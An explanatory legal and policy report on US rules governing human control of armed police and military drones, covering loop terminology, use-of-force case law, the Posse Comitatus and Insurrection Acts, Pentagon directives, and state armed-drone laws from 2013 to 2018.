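# Rules requiring human involvement in domestic use of force by machines

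## Human control of armed police and military machines: the basic terms

Police forces and armies can now put weapons on drones and ground robots. A small body of rules is beginning to define when they may do so and what a person must decide before such a machine hurts someone. These rules appear in statutes, agency directives, city decisions and terms of sale. The domestic rules cover force used against people inside a country by police, or by soldiers doing police work. Much of the vocabulary comes from arguments about war and fits police work imperfectly, so this section starts with a police case.

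In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, tracked a wanted man to a house, where he stopped answering their negotiators. They flew a small drone inside and found him in a dark corner of the garage, unresponsive, with a large knife in his hand. The deputies taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone, and one deputy steered it to within inches of the man until the magnet caught the knife and pulled it away. The team established only after removing the knife that he was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been setting an ambush, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

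That drone carried no weapon. Suppose it had carried a gun, and suppose the deputies could choose how much to leave to the machine.

An armed police drone is a *remote-controlled system* if a person at a distance operates both its movement and its weapon. A deputy might steer it, aim and fire from a screen outside a building. With a *human in the loop*, the drone's software might find a man inside, classify the object in his hand as a knife and propose a shot, but it cannot fire until a deputy approves. With a *human on the loop*, the software picks the target and fires by itself while a deputy watches and can stop it. Under *full autonomy*, also called "human out of the loop", deputies might switch the drone on, send it inside and take no further part.

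The difference between "in" and "on" is clearest when the deputy does nothing. If the deputy hesitates or loses the video, a drone that needs approval to shoot will hold its fire, but one that shoots unless vetoed will go ahead. In the Sacramento garage, a few minutes of doubt were very useful because the deputies had misread the danger.

### Where the terms slip

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the engineering term "loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they contained a human. The Pentagon's categories do not exactly match these. Its directive on autonomous weapons defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of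 autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that operators can override. A drone that chooses and attacks targets itself is therefore an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense even if a deputy can stop it. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with the human out of the loop. An agency could truthfully deny having any "fully autonomous" weapons and still own some that fire unless somebody stops them.

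The Pentagon's *semi-autonomous* category is the nearest match to a human in the loop, but it is looser than that phrase suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so the operator can choose a group, such as a formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to engage the targets in it. Some guided missiles already work this way. On a city street, it is unclear whether "the people behind that barricade" would count as a group, and whether selecting them once would amount to approving each shot. The Pentagon's general requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not make approval of each shot mandatory either.

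An observer cannot tell the level of human control by looking at the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each target. On that account, a human stays in the loop because of procedure as well as design, and an owner can change a procedure much faster than it can replace a fleet.

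DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, would stop using the loop terms altogether. One of his objections is that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who steers and sets adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only managing speed and distance. He also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's part. A deputy who approves a shot after seeing a blurred image for half a second is in the loop just as much as one who has studied the garage for ten minutes. Both objections are sound, but the terms still identify who must act before the machine can fire, and most of the laws and promises in this field use them.

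### Lethal and less-lethal force

Lethal force, which courts usually call deadly force, is force that carries a substantial risk of killing, such as gunfire. A *less-lethal weapon*, such as pepper spray, a Taser or a rubber bullet, is meant to hurt or incapacitate without killing, though it sometimes kills. A rule on armed machines may cover only lethal or only less-lethal weapons. For example, a law against drones with guns leaves a police department free to buy drones with pepper spray.

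The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants no such boundary. It argues for a ban on all weapons on police machines, whether a person or software controls them. Its main reason is mission creep, in which police acquire a tool for extreme emergencies and later use it for protests and petty crime. The argument is strong for crowds. Few American police chiefs would order gunfire into a march, but many have ordered tear gas, so protesters are more likely to face a less-lethal drone than a lethal one. The argument is weaker for the man in the garage, since a Taser on the drone might have spared him from being shot.

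### The ordinary law of police force

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, already governs police use of force, whatever tool officers use.

The leading case on deadly force, *Tennessee v. Garner*, arose from a police shooting in Memphis in October 1974. An officer answering a burglary call saw Edward Garner at a backyard fence, judged him to be 17 or 18 and was "reasonably sure" that he had no weapon. When Garner started to climb, the officer shot him in the back of the head. A Tennessee statute allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled. The U.S. Supreme Court held that killing a suspect is a seizure, and that police may not use deadly force against an apparently unarmed suspect in flight unless it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (reasonable factual grounds)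 to think the suspect may well kill or gravely injure someone.

The opinion draws on two ideas that recur throughout the law of force. Force is *necessary* if police could not have achieved their aim without it, and *proportionate* if the aim was worth the harm. Justice White concluded that catching an ordinary fleeing suspect was not worth killing him: "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape."

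*Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 decision that FindLaw reproduces, extended the Fourth Amendment test to all force, deadly or not, used during an arrest, stop or other seizure of a free person. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, had handcuffed and injured a diabetic man after mistaking his insulin reaction for drunkenness. Judges must ask whether the force was *objectively reasonable* from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and regardless of the officer's motives. They must weigh the severity of the crime, any immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing. The same test governs claims against federal officers.

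The constitutional standard for police force is reasonableness, which is less demanding than strict necessity. The Supreme Court has not required officers to use the least force available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025). A bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2020 would have allowed federal officers to use deadly force only when necessary.

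The test also applies whatever instrument the police use. In 2007 the Court considered the case of an officer who had rammed a fleeing driver's car with a police cruiser. It accepted that the ramming was highly likely to kill or badly injure the driver, but it declined to apply any special rule for deadly force and found the ramming reasonable because the chase endangered bystanders. A court would presumably treat an armed robot the same way.

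But a robot changes the facts that go into the test. A deputy operating a drone from a screen in the driveway faces no immediate threat from a knife in the garage, so if nobody else is in there, a shot from the drone should be harder to justify than one from a deputy within reach of the knife. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Court unanimously rejected some lower courts' practice of judging a shooting only by the moment of danger. Judges must now consider the relevant events that led up to the shooting. For a machine, those could include the decision to arm it and send it in, perhaps an hour before anyone fired.

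The test does not expressly require a person to make the decision. Courts compare the force with what a reasonable officer could have done, regardless of what the actual officer was thinking. A drone that fired by itself at a man lunging at a hostage might pass. None of these cases involved a machine that chose its own target, so it is uncertain how judges would treat one. Courts also apply the test after the event, whereas a rule requiring a human decision applies before the shot. In Memphis, a police review board and a grand jury looked at Garner's death and took no action, and his father had to sue.

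### Two reasons to require a human

One reason for such a rule is to preserve human judgment and accountability in each use of force. When it released *Losing Humanity* in 2012, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible would weaken the law's power to deter. That argument concerned war, but the group's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extended it to policing, where the group expects governments to use such weapons as well. EFF describes how responsibility could be lost after a wrongful killing by a police robot, with the department blaming the manufacturer and the manufacturer invoking trade secrets to keep investigators away from its software.

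EFF doubts that remote control solves the problem, because an officer miles away generally knows less about the scene than one who is present and may feel less sympathy for the person on the screen. The Sacramento case is evidence against the first point, since the drone gave deputies a closer view than they dared to get in person, and gave them time. But it is a single case in which the drone's tool was a magnet, and it doesn't show whether remote officers feel less sympathy.

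The other reason is political. Rulers who want to use force against their own population need people to carry out the orders, and those people can refuse, sometimes in numbers large enough to stop the operation. This check depends on how many people the rulers must persuade, not on anyone's skill in judging a particular shot.

A rule can serve the first purpose without serving the second. A government might, for example, replace the 1,000 officers needed for a crackdown with 1,000 armed drones and obey a law that requires one of 20 operators to approve every shot. An identifiable person then decides each use of force, and if the operators are careful, the law fully meets the requirements of judgment and accountability. But the government now needs the cooperation of only 20 people, whom it can choose, instead of 1,000. The figures are invented, but having one person command many machines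 is a selling point in the arms trade. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". To serve the political purpose, a law would have to limit how many armed machines one person may command or ban the machines from such operations entirely.

### Who makes the rules, and for whom

The Constitution binds governments at every level, so the Supreme Court could strike down Tennessee's statute as it applied to suspects like Garner. Below the Constitution, each rule-maker has limited authority, and no single American body can write a rule for every armed machine in the country.

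Congress can legislate for federal military and police forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, it typically may not require states and localities to adopt or enforce federal policies, but it can encourage them to by attaching conditions to federal money. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a July 2026 bill would require the Defense Department to place intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons under human oversight or approval. The bill would not cover a county sheriff's drone. It also would not cover a military drone with a less-lethal weapon, unless the weapon was used with intent to kill.

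Federal agencies can also set binding rules for themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the source of the Pentagon definitions above, applies to the military departments and every other organization within the department. It does not govern the FBI or the Border Patrol, which belong to other departments. An agency can usually revise its own rules without a vote in Congress.

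States can bind state and local police, but they have little power over federal agents doing federal work. Ohio used this authority in 2026 to regulate police drones through House Bill 251. According to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026), police there must get a warrant for a drone search wherever an in-person search would need one, with several exceptions. This requirement covers searches, so a state that also wants to regulate shooting by drones has to write a separate rule.

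A city governs its own police department, often by controlling its equipment. In July 2026 San Diego lawmakers approved a donated armored vehicle that can breach barriers and release gas, as *San Diego Police to Add TAC-CAT Vehicle for High-Risk Incidents* (2026) reported. Departments also write their own policies, which can be stricter than state law. The Memphis department's policy in 1974 was slightly stricter than the Tennessee statute, although it still allowed the shot that killed Garner. Department policies can also influence courts. Most American departments had forbidden deadly force against nonviolent suspects by the time the Supreme Court ruled on the shooting, and the Court cited this as a reason to doubt that police needed it.

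Suppliers can refuse a sale or set terms of use by contract, but those terms bind only their own customers, and a buyer who is refused can look for another seller. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon "full, unrestricted access" to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

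By mid-2026, most of these bodies had done little about armed police machines specifically. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, an article for EFF, Guariglia (2026) described an "absence of substantial regulation" and warned towns, cities, states and the federal government that they had "precious little time" to act.

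## Limits on soldiers acting as police, 1878 to 2019

The main federal limit on using soldiers as police is the Posse Comitatus Act, which became law on June 18, 1878. A *posse comitatus* is a group of people whom a sheriff summons to suppress lawlessness in the county, like the posse in a Western. *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, a guide from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, traces the Act to the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops were stationed in the South. White supremacists had regained power in the southern states and in Congress, and the Act kept the Army from interfering while those states set up racial segregation. The Center nonetheless defends the principle that soldiers should stay out of civilian government, which Americans had held since the British army's abuses in the colonies.

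The Act is one sentence long. Anyone who "willfully uses any part of" the named armed services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" commits a crime, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes that use. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

The 1878 law named only the Army. Congress later added the Air Force, and the U.S. Code's *Use of Army and Air Force as posse comitatus* (2011) still named only those two services. Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force on December 27, 2021, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force*. The Navy and Marines had long followed the law as a matter of policy. The Coast Guard remains outside it because Congress has given the Coast Guard its own police powers.

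A companion statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, is more specific. It requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that keep members of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps from taking direct part in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity unless another law allows it, according to an Oregon Legislature briefing. Since *Tennessee v. Garner* treats shooting a suspect as a seizure, a soldier who used a drone to shoot one would presumably break this rule, as would a soldier who did so on the street. Flying a camera over the scene and passing the pictures to the police is harder to classify, because the Posse Comitatus Act does not define executing the laws and Congress has authorized many kinds of indirect military support to police.

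Prosecutors have hardly ever used the Act's criminal penalty. The Act's most significant effect comes from the armed forces' own compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018). It therefore depends in practice on commanders and military lawyers turning down missions they think unlawful. The Brennan Center proposes strengthening the Act by letting injured people sue for damages and barring prosecutors from using evidence that soldiers gathered in violation of it.

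### The Insurrection Act

Congress can authorize exceptions, and the Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that do so. Some are outdated, such as one about islands rich in guano. The most important is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws now found at 10 U.S.C. 251 to 255. Presidents invoked these laws many times before and after 1878, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*.

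Section 251 lets the President send troops to suppress an insurrection against a state's government when the state asks for help. Sections 252 and 253 do not require the state's consent. Section 252 lets the President use troops when he considers that obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Section 253 covers obstruction of federal law, as well as violence or conspiracy that deprives people of their constitutional rights when the state cannot or will not protect those rights. Before using troops under any of these sections, the President must issue a proclamation under section 254 ordering the insurgents to disperse. Section 255 extends these provisions to Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

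These conditions concern the emergency and the President's judgment of it. They do not list permitted weapons or set a minimum number of soldiers. Section 253 allows the President to use the militia or the armed forces, or to act "by any other means". That phrase would make it difficult to argue that the statute permits only soldiers on foot, although its drafters were not thinking of drones.

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower invoked these powers, sent about 1,000 Army paratroopers and took control of the Guard, whose members then had to obey him instead of the governor.

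### Three kinds of National Guard duty

The National Guard can serve either a governor or the President, as Little Rock showed. Whether the Posse Comitatus Act binds Guard members depends on their legal status at the time, even if they wear the same uniform and do the same work.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal service (Title 10) | The President | Federal government | Yes |
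| Title 32 | The governor | Federal government | No |
| State active duty | The governor | State | No |

A President can take control of the National Guard without invoking the Insurrection Act by using 10 U.S.C. 12406. It allows a call-up when there is a foreign invasion, a rebellion, or the danger of either, or when the President cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces". The call-up puts Guard members under the Posse Comitatus Act and does not necessarily free them to act as police. The Brennan Center reports that in 2025 a federal judge ruled that a deployment of federalized Guard members and Marines in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

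Title 32 is the more useful status for a President who wants Guard members to do police work. Under it, they can carry out a mission the President requested, at federal expense, while a governor keeps formal command. If a governor cooperates, federal officials can therefore use the Guard for police work without the limits of the Posse Comitatus Act. The Brennan Center wants Congress to extend the Act to these missions.

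Washington, D.C., has no governor, and its National Guard always answers to the President. The Justice Department has nonetheless maintained for years that the D.C. Guard can serve in a non-federal "militia" status, in which the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to it. On that view, the President can use the D.C. Guard for law enforcement at will.

### The Pentagon's rules for helping civilian authorities

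The Defense Department has its own rules on what troops may do for the police. It put them into a federal regulation, *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013), which it withdrew in April 2018. The withdrawal notice, also titled *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2018), explained that the rules were internal policy and would continue as an instruction on the department's website. The department called public comment on the withdrawal unnecessary. In February 2019 it updated the instruction, *DoDI 3025.21* (2013), and revised, among other things, the list of direct help that troops may give.

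A broader Department of Defense order, Directive 3025.18, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), covers every kind of help to civil authorities, in events from floods to riots. Officials must judge each request by six criteria, including "lethality", the potential for lethal force by or against the troops. In general only the Secretary of Defense may approve a loan of arms or aircraft, or support to police where a confrontation with civilians is likely. Troops may respond to a civil disturbance only if the President has also authorized it.

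The directive lets commanders act without that approval in two situations. The first is when a civil authority asks for urgent help to save lives or prevent suffering or great damage to property. A commander may respond at once, but may not subject civilians to military power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory", so soldiers can pull people from a flood but not enforce a curfew. The second situation falls under *emergency authority*, which does allow force against civilians. A commander may temporarily act to quell a large, unexpected disturbance when local authorities have lost control and it is impossible to get the President's authorization in time.

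The Brennan Center disputes the legal basis of emergency authority, arguing that the Posse Comitatus Act allows only express exceptions and that no clause of the Constitution expressly gives commanders such a power. No court has tested the claim. The Center also points out that the 2018 withdrawal repealed the regulation in which the department had claimed the power to use troops to protect federal property when local governments would not. But Directive 3025.18 still authorizes the use of federal forces when necessary to protect federal property or functions.

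Separate rules govern the use of force. The military's standing rules for domestic missions generally allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), a directive on guarding bases and keeping order, covers civilian employees and contractors who carry firearms, among others. Such rules govern when an armed person may shoot, and they also work for remote-controlled systems as long as an operator decides whether to fire.

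### Armed military drones at home

By 2015 the military had rarely flown drones for civilian authorities. The Pentagon's inspector general counted fewer than twenty cases since 2006, including requests the department had refused, according to Aftergood's (2016) *DoD Use of Domestic Drones Complies with Law, IG Says*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Under a Pentagon memorandum of February 17, 2015, which Aftergood quotes, armed military drones "may not be used in the United States" for anything "other than training, exercises, and testing purposes". The ban covered all other missions, including flying over a riot or guarding a base. The memorandum also required both a legal basis and the Secretary's approval for surveillance of Americans, according to a USA Today report excerpted in Common Dreams' *War Zone Tactics Come Home* (2016).

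Defense Secretary James Mattis rescinded that memorandum in August 2018 and replaced it with the Department of Defense's *Guidance for the Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), which was meant to speed up approvals. The new guidance does not repeat the sentence on armed drones. It has a table listing permitted missions and the official who may approve each one, and armed drones appear only in an entry on training. The Secretary must personally approve exercises with armed drones outside restricted airspace, as well as any mission not in the table.

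The change matters most on military bases. Under the 2018 table, senior commanders may approve drones of up to 1,320 pounds to protect their installations, and may delegate that authority to the officers who run those installations. The entry does not mention weapons. A cautious lawyer would read it as covering only unarmed drones, since the table names armed drones explicitly elsewhere, and would refer any proposal for armed ones to the Secretary. Even then, the Secretary can now approve what the 2015 memorandum prohibited.

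Directive 3025.18 still expressly bans armed drones in defense support of civil authorities (DSCA): "Use of armed UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] for DSCA operations is not authorized." The directive lets the Secretary approve unarmed drones for these missions but names no one who may waive the ban on armed ones.

A Secretary who wanted an armed drone over a riot would still have two options. The simpler is to amend the directive, which requires no vote in Congress. The other is to rely on the 2018 memorandum, which gives the Secretary power over every unlisted use and says in a footnote that it is "authoritative over any contradiction in guidance or directives until amended". A lawyer could argue that this power overrides the ban, but the argument is weak because the memorandum itself lists Directive 3025.18 as the guidance for support to police. The two can easily be read together to mean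 that the Secretary decides on unlisted missions but armed support to civil authorities remains banned. Either way, the FAS summary of a Pentagon manual indicates that using a drone to help control a disturbance also requires the President's authorization.

The ban has gaps even if nobody waives it. It covers only aircraft, so a ground robot with a gun would fall under the directive's general procedure for potentially lethal equipment, which the Secretary can approve. The directive also excludes some military support to counter-drug operations and does not bind Guard members on state active duty. They are subject to the stricter 2018 memorandum, under which a governor may use the military's smaller drones only for search and rescue or to assess an incident such as a disaster. The memorandum gives monitoring protesters as an example of improper use. But its definition of a military drone seems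 to exclude drones that a state has bought with its own money and flies on purely state missions.

As of August 2026 the ban was still in force. *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name), included Directive 3025.18 and showed no change since March 2018. The status of Mattis's 2018 memorandum is less certain. FAS described it as still in effect in an article on a February 2021 manual, and the Navy issued instructions two months later that appear to carry it out. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) then widened commanders' authority over small drones, and it is unclear how much of the memorandum's policy remains.

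### What the rules leave to the machine

All these rules determine who may enforce the law and on whose order, but none requires a human decision in the operation of a weapon. Directive 3025.18 bans armed drones from one kind of mission but does not prescribe what an operator must do if the Pentagon ever allows them. The Pentagon addresses that in its separate directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

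In 1878 Congress had little reason to regulate who decided to fire, because a soldier always did. Nor did it need to set a minimum number of soldiers, because any President who wanted to police a hostile city had to send many. Under Section 12406, the President still calls up Guard members "in such numbers as he considers necessary", and the orders go through the governors. Such a mobilization is hard to hide, and it gives thousands of people a chance to object.

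The Posse Comitatus Act gives soldiers a legal reason to object when a deployment is unlawful. They lose that reason once a President validly invokes the Insurrection Act. A soldier may still refuse an order that is illegal in itself, such as one to shoot peaceful marchers, but the mission as a whole is lawful, and anyone who refuses to take part risks a court-martial. The remaining limits on the President are how many soldiers the job requires and how many are willing to do it.

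## The first laws on armed drones, 2013 to 2018

The first American laws on armed drones grew out of concern about video surveillance. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's minutes on the state's drone bill, *2015 House Judiciary HB 1328* (2015), record a state senator named Casper describing how police might buy four $500 drones, keep two of them over Fargo at all times, and hire two people to watch the video. Another senator, Armstrong, compared this with police helicopters, which offer much the same view but cost so much to fly that departments use them sparingly. Cheap drones removed the limit that expense had placed on police surveillance, which was similar to the limit that the need for willing soldiers places on a President.

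Legislators in many states responded with privacy bills, which typically required police to get a warrant before using a drone to look for evidence. Some sponsors added a sentence about weapons.

### Weapon clauses in privacy laws

Virginia enacted one of the earliest laws on armed drones in April 2013. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 796* (2013) barred state and local police from flying drones until July 2015, except for training, rescues and alerts such as those for missing children. A single sentence in the law also barred state and local agencies from deploying a "weaponized" drone or facilitating its use, and this ban had no end date.

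In 2015 Virginia replaced the moratorium with a warrant requirement and kept the weapon ban. The Code of Virginia's current *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by public bodies; search warrant required* lists many situations in which police may fly drones without a warrant, including an immediate danger to any person. The weapon ban begins "In no case" and has no emergency exception. Police in Virginia can therefore fly a camera drone into a hostage scene without a warrant, but they cannot arm it with a gun or a Taser. The ban exempts operations at the spaceport and naval facilities on Wallops Island, as well as drones that disable other drones.

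Maine's clause is almost the same. It appears among the surveillance rules in the Maine Legislature's *Regulation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* and forbids state and local police to use a weaponized drone or facilitate its use. Governor Paul LePage had vetoed a similar bill in 2014. Maine Public (2015) reported that the 2015 bill became law because he missed the constitutional deadline to veto it. A State Police major testified against the bill but knew of no drones in use for investigations anywhere in Maine, so the law ended no known investigative use.

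Oregon also began by restricting government, with a 2013 law that forbade public bodies to operate a drone capable of firing a projectile, directing a laser "or otherwise being used as a weapon". The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4066* (2016) replaced this ban with a criminal offense that applies to anyone. *House Bill 3047* (2017) added felony penalties for firing the weapon and banned anyone from using projectile drones for "crowd management".

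The other early laws took Oregon's second approach and made armed drones a crime for anyone. Vermont's law forbids anyone to "equip a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon", as reprinted in the National Agricultural Law Center's *States' Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Laws*. Wisconsin set one of the heaviest penalties, which the defense firm Grieve Law describes in *Weaponized drone possession Wisconsin (Fines & Penalties)*.

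| State | Police barred? | Private persons barred? | What the law forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (2013, 2015) | Yes, with other state and local agencies | No | Deploying a weaponized drone or facilitating its use | None in the section, but courts exclude the evidence |
| Maine (2015) | Yes | No | Using a weaponized drone or facilitating its use | None in the clause |
| Oregon (2013, 2016) | Yes, since 2013 | Yes, since 2016 | Operating a drone that can fire a bullet or projectile, or one built to cause serious injury | Misdemeanor; felony if it fires or seriously injures someone |
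| Wisconsin (2014) | Yes, as persons | Yes | Weaponized drones | Felony: up to six years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| North Carolina (2014) | Yes, as persons | Yes | Possessing or using a drone with a weapon attached | Felony |
| Nevada (2015) | Yes, as persons | Yes | Weaponizing a drone or operating a weaponized one | Felony |
| Vermont (2016) | Yes, as persons | Yes | Equipping a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon, or firing a projectile from one | Up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both |

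A ban that applies to "any person" should cover police officers unless the legislature exempts them. Oregon's statute supports that reading. In *Chapter 837* of the Oregon Revised Statutes, the neighboring sections on harassing landowners and flying over power plants expressly exempt police, but the section on weapons does not. It allows nonlethal projectiles only if the user has federal authorization, gives notice, carries $1 million of liability insurance and does not intend to injure anyone. A beanbag round fired at a suspect would fail the last condition.

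The laws aimed only at government are weaker on punishment. Virginia's bill, as first filed, would have made it a crime to operate a drone as a weapon, according to LegiScan's *VA SB1301* (2015). The enacted section has no such crime. It makes evidence from an unlawful flight inadmissible, which is a sensible way to deter illegal searches, because police search to get evidence, but would do little to deter a shooting. Read literally, it could even keep a drone's video of an unlawful shooting out of the victim's lawsuit, since the exclusion applies to both civil and criminal proceedings.

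### North Dakota in 2015

North Dakota's law is the best known of the group because it made headlines as the first to legalize armed police drones. Its sponsor, Republican state representative Rick Becker, had wanted to ban them.

Becker's first drone bill passed the House in 2013 but failed in the Senate, partly because the state was bidding to host a federal drone test site. His 2015 bill, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328*, was mainly about search warrants, but it also forbade state agencies to authorize a drone armed with "any lethal or nonlethal weapons". Its examples included firearms, pepper spray and beanbag guns.

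North Dakota's police association and Commerce Department, the sheriff of Grand Forks County and an economic development group opposed the bill at hearings in early February. They said little about weapons. The sheriff thought existing law protected privacy, and the Commerce Department and the development group feared that a restrictive law would put the state on a list of places for drone companies to avoid. The committee's chairman, Kim Koppelman, asked law enforcement to suggest amendments.

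The police draft came back on February 18 without the words "or nonlethal" and the list of examples. Koppelman apologized for the rush and explained that the majority leader wanted every bill out that day. One member said she was seeing the amendments for the first time. The minutes record no discussion of the weapons clause. The committee approved the bill nine to four, and the police association dropped its opposition. Its lobbyist, Bruce Burkett, later told senators that the association had written 85 percent of the new language.

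Michael Reitan, the association's president and the police chief of West Fargo, explained the change in a radio interview that summer. He said departments with SWAT teams wanted to be able to use drones to deliver nonlethal munitions in some situations, such as when a suspect is barricaded in a building, and perhaps to release pepper spray. This is a serious argument in a case like the Sacramento garage, where such a drone could also save officers from having to go in.

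Becker told the Senate committee in March that a decision to use even a nonlethal weapon becomes depersonalized when the person making it is away from the scene, whereas an officer on the ground can take a further look. New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) quotes him telling the hearing, "Drones should not be weaponized. Period." The minutes record only one question on the subject. A senator asked whether police could still use a drone against a rabid animal, and Becker thought they could.

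He still accepted the compromise because the warrant requirement had survived. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 17, the House agreed to the final version 78 to 14, and the governor signed it on April 15, according to LegiScan's *ND HB1328* (2015). The enacted clause forbids a law enforcement agency to authorize the use of a drone "armed with any lethal weapons". Senators also checked that the law would not apply to the state's National Guard, which was flying drones over Afghanistan.

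No North Dakota law had previously stopped police from arming a drone with anything, including a gun, so headlines suggesting that the state had given them a new power were misleading. The *Grand Forks Herald* reviewed legislation from 2013 to 2015 and found that police in 43 other states could also put a less-lethal weapon on a drone. Only six states banned both lethal and less-lethal weapons. The article is among the testimony in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2017 House Judiciary HB 1167* (2017).

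The same article shows that the immediate stakes were small. The Grand Forks sheriff's department was the only police agency in the state with clearance to fly drones. Its unit had flown 16 missions, and a committee at the local university had approved only five uses, such as photographing crash scenes and searching for missing people, none of which involved a weapon. The sheriff, Bob Rost, said his own policy had forbidden armed drones since 2012 and that his department "wouldn't even think of it". Becker replied that policies change and that the state should not have to rely on those of each city and county. Becker's argument was stronger, because a sheriff who does not want armed drones loses nothing from a ban, and the next sheriff may want them.

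### The second attempt

In 2017, Becker introduced another bill to extend the ban to less-lethal weapons and let people sue police who broke the drone law.

By then, there had been months of confrontation in North Dakota between police and people protesting against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Becker used the protests as his example, saying that police work of that kind should be done by "boots on the ground" because that is the human component. Jennifer Cook of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that shooting from a distance is inaccurate and that an armed drone could set off a panic in a large crowd. She also questioned the weapons' safety, citing 39 deaths in 2015 connected with police use of Tasers.

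Burkett spoke against the bill for the police association, but he told the committee that he was against weaponizing drones and that the association would have "no problem" with the first part. He objected to the lawsuits, which he thought singled out police when they had done nothing wrong. The committee could have deleted the second part and passed the first, but it recommended rejecting the whole bill. One member called the bill "largely a press reaction" and another called it "a step too far". The House voted it down 36 to 56, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1167* (2017).

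The less-lethal exception survived even though the police lobbyist who had asked for it in 2015 no longer argued for it. It was already law, and most legislators trusted the police and saw no misuse to correct.

### Connecticut's exception for police

Connecticut's debate began when a teenager in the town of Clinton posted YouTube videos of drones he had fitted with a handgun and a flamethrower. A legislative committee then endorsed a bill against armed drones that covered both police and civilians but let police bomb squads use drones on explosives. According to the Connecticut House Democrats' *PRI Committee Endorses Drones Bill*, one supporter of the bill reasoned that a mistake in the air endangers more people, no matter who is flying.

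In 2017 the legislature's Judiciary Committee took up H.B. 7260, a new bill that would again have made it a crime to arm a drone. On March 29 the committee amended it to exempt the police, which would have let them use drones with lethal as well as less-lethal weapons. The legislature would have left a police body, the state's police training council, to decide when a drone could shoot someone. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis*, the council would have written a model policy on drones, including weaponized ones, and every department would have had to adopt a policy at least as strict and report on its drones each year.

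This went further than North Dakota, where guns on police drones remained illegal. The ACLU's Connecticut branch supported the original bill but opposed the amended one. According to DroneLife, a drone industry news site, the exception led the public and the media to treat the whole measure as a bill to arm the police, although most of it restricted civilians.

The bill died in the Public Safety and Security Committee. The ACLU of Connecticut (2017) reported that the committee voted on May 1 to reject it, while DroneLife reported that the committee took no action. The ACLU called the outcome a victory for civil rights. The bill's defeat stopped the legislature from endorsing armed police drones but did not forbid them. It also meant that the proposed ban on armed civilian drones, which hardly anyone had opposed, did not become law.

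### Section 363: the federal rule

Congress passed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act the next year, and it became law on October 5, 2018. Section 363 forbids anyone to operate a drone equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon unless the head of the FAA authorizes it. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, which does not create a criminal record. Rupprecht Law's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018* collects the act's drone provisions.

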